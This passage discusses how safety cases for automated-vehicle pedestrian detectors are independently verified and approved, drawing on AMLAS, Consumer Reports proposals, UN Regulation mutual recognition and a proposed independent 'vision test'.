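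AMLAS reduces this risk by keeping verification data from the developers and having the verification team look for difficult cases. An independent reviewer can go further and try to disprove the main claim, for instance by searching for pedestrians that all the sensors miss. This works only if the reviewer has the detector, the raw data and enough time.

Consumer Reports asks for independent assessment of the claims in safety cases, which it warns could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". It is most concerned about the United States, where NHTSA normally intervenes only after a vehicle is on the road. It also asks for objective criteria to decide whether a system matches a competent and careful human driver. Without them, assessors could disagree about, for example, whether such a driver would have seen a child behind a van.

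Discretion matters even more when countries recognise each other's approvals, as they do under the UN Regulation. According to the January minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked about the competence the draft requires of approval authorities. The British representative replied that the requirement applies only to the authority that grants an approval, not to those that receive it. A country may therefore have to rely on the judgement of a foreign authority whose assessors are less experienced or less strict than its own.

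Outsiders can check little of this. Anyone can download SMIRK and look for errors in its safety case, but a commercial case may contain trade secrets, and a company can describe a software fix as validated without publishing the tests. Consumer Reports proposes that companies at least report the miles driven with the system engaged, because crash counts are hard to interpret without that figure. The number of encounters and the method used to find misses would be more informative about perception.

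Authorities could also require minimum tests alongside the safety case. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults, 59 per cent strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20 per cent somewhat supported one. If an independent laboratory tested a detector on 3,000 secret, randomly chosen encounters and the detector missed none, the upper bound on its miss probability would be 1 in 1,000. The test could not prove that the car is safe, but it would stop a poor detector from being approved because of a well-written argument.
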